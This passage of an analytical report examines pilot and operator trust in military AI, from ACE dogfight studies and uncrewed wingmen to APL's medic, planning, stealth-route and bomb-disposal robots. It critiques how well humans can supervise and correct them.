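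Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) extended the research to flight tests in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. In an experiment with nine in-flight scenarios, nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked over to check on it, and how hard they were working mentally. They found that these measures could indicate trust in real time and checked them against questionnaires. They left it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, so the measures can't yet be used to judge whether a pilot was right to take over.

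Takeover counts are hard to interpret because they depend on both the machine and the pilot. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a briefing for aviation officials, Javorsek (2022), an Air Force colonel who had earlier managed ACE, recommended judging combat autonomy by flight hours per disengagement, much as companies testing self-driving cars use miles per disengagement. Highland and colleagues instead used disengagements as a sign of trust. If pilots become complacent and stop taking over, the hours per disengagement go up and the AI looks more reliable, even though it hasn't improved. To separate the AI's reliability from the pilot's trust, someone other than the pilot has to judge whether each takeover was necessary.

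Javorsek also pointed out that the Air Force had one test aircraft and "very few" flight hours, while by an estimate he cited, it would take 275 million miles to prove that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. He wanted to turn crewed aircraft into test vehicles and introduce automation one function at a time. One such function, tested in 2017 on the aircraft that later became the X-62A, kept the gun sight on the target during the last part of an attack, and the pilots all liked it. A pilot can learn the limits of a single aiming aid much more easily than those of an agent that flies the whole fight.

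DARPA held a simulator event on trust in January 2023 and planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year. It is unclear whether anyone has published results from those flights.

In the most recent published ACE study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), Smith and Schnell tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the AI and their other tasks. The aircraft flew real combat maneuvers, but the AI's control of it was simulated. With the system on, pilots performed better, reported a lower mental workload and trusted the AI more. The higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before.

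### Uncrewed wingmen and the Air Force in 2026

In 2024 DARPA's next goal for ACE was to have a human and an AI pilot fight on the same side. It is unclear whether the program reached that goal, and as of February 2026 its page listed neither results nor an end date. The Air Force's practical interest has moved to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. This crewed-uncrewed teaming makes it harder to calibrate trust because the pilot is no longer aboard the aircraft the AI is flying and may have several to supervise.

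*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes a simulator study conducted outside ACE. From an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy air defenses and leave decoys alone. A tablet displayed the system's confidence that each object was a real target, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some scores misleading. Participants could check the data from individual aircraft, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission.

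Scielzo and Lin report that the ratings were a useful indicator of trust. Their experiment is closer to a decision about force than a dogfight is, since participants had to decide whether to believe the machine before they attacked. One weakness is that the missions with an extra task, avoiding hostile boats, also had more accurate scores (seven out of ten, compared with two out of ten in the other missions), which makes it harder to separate the effects of a heavy workload from those of a reliable machine.

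In another simulator study, 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored groups of four uncrewed aircraft, and some groups included a faulty one. The fault did not lower the pilots' trust in the reliable aircraft, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Their trust was calibrated in this respect if the fault was confined to one aircraft, but if all four ran the same software, the pilots should probably have become more wary of the others too.

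Kendall, who has left office, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and these aircraft (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Simulations can show pilots many failures cheaply, but the X-62A flights had already revealed differences between simulation and reality. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a Navy tactics instructor emphasized real flying more and said that aviators must be able to trust uncrewed wingmen as much as human ones. That target is questionable because an uncrewed wingman may deserve more trust than a person at some tasks and much less at others.

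Officials disagree, at least in tone, about how much to hand over to AI. Kendall said "Let the AI do it" that same month when he compared machines with human operators (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). In May, Vice President JD Vance had told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*).

In September 2026, *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reported an expert's view that the Air Force must build trust in AI, along with warnings about fast, reckless enemy agents that may operate under less oversight. A faster enemy gives the Air Force a reason to rely more on AI but doesn't make that AI more reliable. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), published the same month, said that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions.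 The training would need to cover the agents' failures.

Pilots could also learn about those failures after each mission, with help from an AI assistant. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes one that the laboratory is adding to the debriefings of an experimental Air Force unit for uncrewed wingmen. But pilots would also have to judge when to believe the assistant.

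## Robots for soldiers, medics and bomb-disposal teams

APL's research on ground robots ranges from mechanical arms that a paralyzed man guided with brain signals to vehicles that plan their own route past enemy lookouts. In some projects a person controls part of each movement, while in others the person gives only an order or a set of priorities. The robot's software has to infer more of what the person meant when it receives less human input.

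### Two robotic arms and a brain implant

*Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* (Handelman, Osborn and colleagues, 2022) tested shared control, in which a person and a machine each supply part of the commands for one task. A 49-year-old man with a spinal cord injury used two robotic arms, one holding a fork and the other a knife, to cut and eat a pastry. He could move his shoulders and elbows a little but could barely move his fingers, and he had electrodes in both sides of his brain.

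Placing two robotic hands takes 12 values, three for the position and three for the orientation of each hand. The man controlled at most four of them at a time. He did this by attempting to open a hand, pinch two fingers or bend a wrist. These gestures gave him four directions per hand, and a voice told him at each step which robot movements those directions controlled. In training data, the software identified the attempted gesture about 64% of the time for the left hand and 68% for the right, compared with 20% for guessing.

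| Stage | What the man controlled | What the robots supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a piece | The fork's position over the pastry | Bringing the fork to the food |
| Choosing its size | The knife's position | Bringing the knife to the food |
| Cutting | Knife down, fork back and to the right | All other positions and angles |
| Eating | The last movement into his mouth | Carrying the food to his face |

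The robots performed most of the task, while the man decided which piece to eat and how big it should be. Software also kept each hand inside a small zone so that a misread gesture couldn't send the knife far off course.

The robots also had to detect when he had finished a step. They waited for him to start moving a hand, then treated a pause of more than 1.1 seconds as a sign that he was satisfied. When the researchers set these limits badly, steps ended before the fork or knife was where he wanted it. The rule can also treat hesitation as approval, which does little harm with a pastry but would matter more on a more dangerous machine.

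The man made 37 attempts in one session. In seven he cut a piece of food and brought it to his face, and in another seven he cut a piece but it fell off the fork. Eleven attempts ended because the fork missed the food. In the other 12 he got as far as using the knife and fork together. Most of the attempts took place while the researchers were still adjusting the system, so seven out of 37 is a poor estimate of how well the adjusted system works. The article doesn't include a separate figure for the adjusted system.

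Handelman and colleagues call the study an "exploratory proof of concept". They did not include a comparison meal in which the robots did everything, although the robots already had the approximate positions of the plate, the food and the man's mouth. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the dropped food was due to his control, or how much he valued the choices it gave him.

### A medic with two robots

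David Handelman, the APL roboticist who led the feeding study, also leads a project on robots that take orders from medics, who can't guide a robot's hand while treating a patient. In 2023, Johns Hopkins APL's *Medics and Machines* described the project's aim as adjustable autonomy, which means changing during a task whether the person or the robot acts, and when.

The team's test scenario has one medic, several casualties and two four-legged robots. The medic starts pumping air into a patient's lungs with a hand-held bag and asks the first robot, which has an arm, to fetch a breathing tube. Once the tube is in, the robot takes over pumping the bag and the medic moves on to other patients. The second robot finds another casualty, measures vital signs and sends the readings to the medic.

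The medic chooses when to give the bag to the robot, so that handoff is fairly safe. Taking it back is harder because the medic may have both hands on someone else when the robot's grip fails. That would violate Greenberg and Marble's condition that the person must be free to take over. The patient can't wait long for air, and APL's description of the scenario includes no fallback for this case.

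Handelman's team gave people and robots a shared "playbook", a written breakdown of the task and who does each part. People would supply the outline and robots would learn some of the steps. Handelman said that playbooks help teammates predict one another and that the team believes they will promote trust. A medic who can look up what the robot is supposed to do next can more easily notice when the robot does something else.

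By 2024 the team was building robots on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can interpret ordinary speech. Johns Hopkins APL's *From Tool to Teammate* describes ConceptGraphs, software from APL and several universities that lets a robot build a three-dimensional map and label the objects in it. A person can then ask for "everything with four wheels" without naming each type of vehicle. Building the map took several minutes, and the robot needed more time whenever it moved somewhere new.

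The article also describes a hypothetical medic who asks a robot to find casualties and take them to safety. The robot would work out what "safety" means, which depends on where the enemy is, how long help will take and whether moving patients would worsen their injuries. A medic who gives this order delegates a medical and tactical judgment as well as the task of moving patients, unless the robot first reports where it plans to go.

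### How an order becomes a plan

Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2024), in *ConceptAgent*, describe how the software turns a spoken or written order into action:

1. A language model proposes actions that might help carry out the order, such as going to a cabinet and opening it.
2. The model scores possible sequences of actions by how well they serve the goal and how few steps they waste.
3. Before each action, separate software checks its preconditions. To search a cabinet, for example, the robot has to be within reach, the door has to be open and the gripper has to be empty.
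4. If a condition is not met, the robot doesn't act. The software sends the language model a list of the unmet conditions, and the model changes the plan.

That list would also help a medic understand why the robot has stopped, but this design sends it to the language model. The model also writes the preconditions. In one test it wrote 38, of which 37 matched an expert's list of 42, so the check lacked some conditions the expert thought necessary.

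On 40 of the harder tasks in a simulated kitchen, the checks and the scoring together raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The researchers then had a real four-legged robot pick up objects and put them somewhere else, and it succeeded in six of 30 trials. Four of those successes came in the ten trials with the least clutter, after the researchers had dealt with objects that gave the robot trouble and moved others within easy reach. The abstract reports only the 40% success rate from those ten trials.

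Rivera and colleagues report that the robot's plans were highly accurate in every trial and that it never failed to navigate. But it failed to find the object in eight of 30 trials, and it put the object down correctly in only six of the 13 trials that reached that step. A medic who read the plans beforehand would have found nothing wrong with them. To judge when to rely on this robot, the medic would need to know that it performs poorly in clutter, which is usually present where people have just been wounded.

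A year later, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues tested a planner called SCLPlan in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025). An engineer writes the rules for each action. A language model turns the order into a formal goal, and a conventional planning program searches for steps that reach it. If the program finds none, the language model picks the next action and the program checks it against the rules. When the action isn't possible yet, the program works out what the robot has to do first.

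A real robot completed all ten tasks with SCLPlan, five with the language model alone and three with the conventional planner alone. If SCLPlan and the language model were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Ten successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five for SCLPlan.

The 20% and 100% results, a year apart, are not directly comparable because the tasks were different and Byrd and colleagues entered the properties of the relevant objects by hand to keep perception errors from obscuring the planning.

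The rules determine whether the robot can do something, but not whether the medic wanted it. The language model writes the goal, and the planning program pursues it even if the model misinterpreted the order. A medic who says "take him behind the wall" may mean the near side or the far side, and the rules would allow both. If the model chose the wrong side, a better planner would only make the robot more likely to take the patient there. The obvious time to correct the goal is just after the model writes it, when the robot could repeat it in plain words and wait for a yes.

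APL wants its robots to ask for clarification when an order is unclear. In *Training Robots to Plan and React Like Humans* (2025), researcher Corban Rivera says that a robot should be able to "come back with follow-up questions to sort out any ambiguity". But the robot won't ask if its software misses the ambiguity and confidently picks the wrong interpretation, such as the wrong side of a wall.

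SCLPlan's robot could already talk to people. In one test, a researcher told it to put a bag next to a traffic cone and mentioned that a person nearby knew something about the bag. That person offered to hand over the bag in exchange for a drink, and the robot completed the task. On a battlefield, the software would also need to distinguish people who are allowed to give the robot new instructions from people who are not.

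### What the medic project had reached by August 2026

In *Heads-Up, Hands-Off Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI*, presented at a military health conference, Handelman (2026) said that robots should shift between remote control, shared control and high-level orders "while preserving medic authority". Medics would direct the robots by voice, without looking at a screen or holding a controller.

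The results were preliminary. Prototypes had shown "limited natural-language interaction", coordinated their movement and shared information about their surroundings. Handelman rated the planning methods, including SCLPlan, as still at a low level of technical readiness. The team was starting to combine them in scenarios with mannequins as casualties, and planned to move on to supervised medical tasks and an evaluation with medics. It is therefore too early to say whether medics would keep their authority in practice, especially when they have several patients to treat and the robot is usually right.

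Handelman lists a casualty-care scenario with "no good options" among APL's future projects, involving rules of engagement and the commander's intent. If a robot can reach only one of two dying soldiers, either someone must have decided in advance how it should choose, or a medic must be reachable in time to make the choice.

### Hidden routes and damage reports

In a demonstration with the Army Research Laboratory, robots had to reach a target location without being seen and then assess battle damage. They used a planner called STALC for the approach. *Stratified Topological Autonomy for Long-Range Coordination (STALC)* (Duggan, Goertz and colleagues, 2025) explains the planner in detail.

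STALC starts with a map of the terrain and the places where enemy observers are likely to be. It finds areas of cover and the least visible paths between them, then gives each path a penalty that rises with exposure. Robots can reduce the penalty by crossing in formation or by having teammates keep watch (overwatch). In one example, two robots on watch take up to 60 points off the penalty for a dangerous crossing, and each additional robot takes off only two more. The planner looks for the set of routes with the lowest total penalty, counting time as well as exposure. In simulations without the formation bonuses, it found the best plan in under five seconds for teams of up to 200 robots.

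People still decide where the robots should go, where the enemy probably is and, by setting numerical weights, how much time to give up for safety. In a forest test, two robots were going to cross an exposed stretch together. When the researchers gave overwatch more weight, the robots took turns instead, one watching while the other moved. In a town, raising the weight on overwatch by 30% produced very different routes. Duggan and colleagues describe this as control over the robots' behavior, which is true if the person choosing the weight can foresee its effect. A commander could choose between two routes drawn on a map much more easily than between weights of 1.0 and 1.3.

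The researchers scored the robots' protection by adding the shares of the distance they traveled in cover, in formation and under a teammate's watch. Two robots that crossed in formation scored 1.78 out of 3, two that took turns scored 1.65, and a robot on its own scored 0.85. But a lone robot can earn points only for cover, so its maximum score is 1. A comparison with routes planned by experienced soldiers would have been more informative. A camera at the observer's position also captured the robots on parts of the forest route.

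In the later demonstration, the robots started with limited information about threats, updated their plans as they went, and reached their target undetected, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors*. The undated account omits how many attempts the robots made and what a person could change once the robots were moving.

In the second part, robots patrolled an area and produced battle damage assessments (judgments of what a strike has done to its target) "with minimal human intervention". According to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*, the Army laboratory's robots for this job can understand and answer ordinary language, so a soldier could presumably question a robot about its report.

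A robot that only reports damage falls outside Directive 3000.09's weapon categories, but its report may determine whether a force strikes again. Suppose a force hits 100 vehicles and destroys 80, and the robot assesses each one correctly 90% of the time. It will report 26 vehicles as still working: 18 of the 20 survivors and eight of the 80 wrecks. An officer who orders a second strike on all 26 will hit those eight wrecks, perhaps while people are pulling out the wounded. The officer formally makes the decision, but can't make it well without knowing that nearly a third of the vehicles reported as working are wrecks. APL published no accuracy figures for the assessments.

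### One order for several robots

In September 2025 APL and Microsoft demonstrated MAESTRO, a planner built on language models that directs different kinds of robots. According to APL, researcher David Patrone began with simple orders, such as having a ground robot take five steps forward, and worked up to "search this area and find a cold bag". To find the bag, MAESTRO picked the robot with a heat-sensing camera, worked out how far away it was, moved it into position and read the bag's temperature.

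Patrone chose the goal, and the software chose the robot, the sensor and the movements. This division is sensible for finding a bag, where a mistake is easy to see and harmless. But Patrone, a leading robotics researcher at APL, would know better than most soldiers how to phrase an order for such a system. APL called the event an initial proof of concept and did not report a success rate or a comparison with an operator who directed each robot separately.

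MAESTRO used language models on Microsoft's cloud service, so a unit could lose access to them if its communications were jammed. Smaller models can run on the robot itself, but they may plan worse. When Byrd and colleagues ran ten simulated household tasks ten times each, SCLPlan succeeded every time with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 77% of the time with a small model and 32% with an even smaller one. Newer small models are probably better, but a soldier would still need to know which model the robot was using, because an order that is safe with one model could be unwise with another.

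Bart Paulhamus, who leads APL's Intelligent Systems Center, spoke of systems that might one day support hundreds or thousands of robots. If each robot needs one decision from its operator every ten minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, 20 robots take up all of the operator's time. With 100 robots, the operator would have to leave four out of five decisions to the software or approve them without reviewing them.

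### Clearing unexploded ordnance

APL is also working with the Army and Navy to automate a robot that bomb-disposal teams already use, the Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II. APL reported in June 2026 that the robot is to search large areas such as airfields, avoid obstacles and locate explosives from a distance. Christopher Korpela, an APL roboticist, said that once the robot identifies a threat, it "will be capable of placing a charge" or otherwise making the device safe before continuing.

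The case for automation is strong here because every task the robot takes over is one that a technician doesn't have to do next to a bomb. But Korpela's description goes straight from identifying the threat to placing the charge, and it is unclear whether a technician would have to approve that step. On an airfield, there is usually time to get approval. A technician looking at the robot's pictures might recognize that the object is harmless scrap, or see a fuel line too close to risk an explosion.

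Human approval wouldn't help with explosives the robot misses. If the robot finds 98 out of 100, a technician who checks all 98 will see that it was right every time and may come to trust it completely, while two remain under the runway. To calibrate that trust, testers have to bury a known number of dummy explosives and count how many the robot misses, in each kind of soil and weather where teams will use it.

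The project was still at the prototype stage in June, and the developers were running field experiments and using feedback from operators to refine the system. Operators can report an awkward control or a confusing display, but they can't report a missed bomb that they don't know about.

### Testing the operators

The Navy also needs people to supervise uncrewed vessels. In 2023 Johns Hopkins APL announced a tool that scores how well these vessels' maneuvers follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. It is unclear whether APL has published any comparable study of the people who would have to notice a bad maneuver and take over.

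Demonstrations like those with the Army and Microsoft show that a system can do a task at least once, usually with its developers nearby. They seldom include a comparison group working without the system, a count of the operators' errors, or a case where somebody has to catch the robot's mistake.

Researchers can measure how well people understand what a robot did in their absence without running the test on a battlefield. In *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024), who are not at APL, had a robot work unsupervised for 40 minutes. They then gave 30 people summaries of what it had recorded, as picture sequences, short videos or text, and tested how accurately they could work out what the robot had seen and done. A medic returning to a robot after treating another patient has the same problem and less time to read.

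APL's planned evaluation with medics could also test how well they catch the robot's mistakes. Suppose each medic treats 20 mannequins and the robot reports the wrong pulse for four of them. The researchers could count how many wrong readings the medic acts on and how many correct ones the medic wastes time checking, then compare the medic's care with that of medics working without a robot. If medics with the robot treat more patients but miss all four errors, the robot has made them faster but weakened their judgment.
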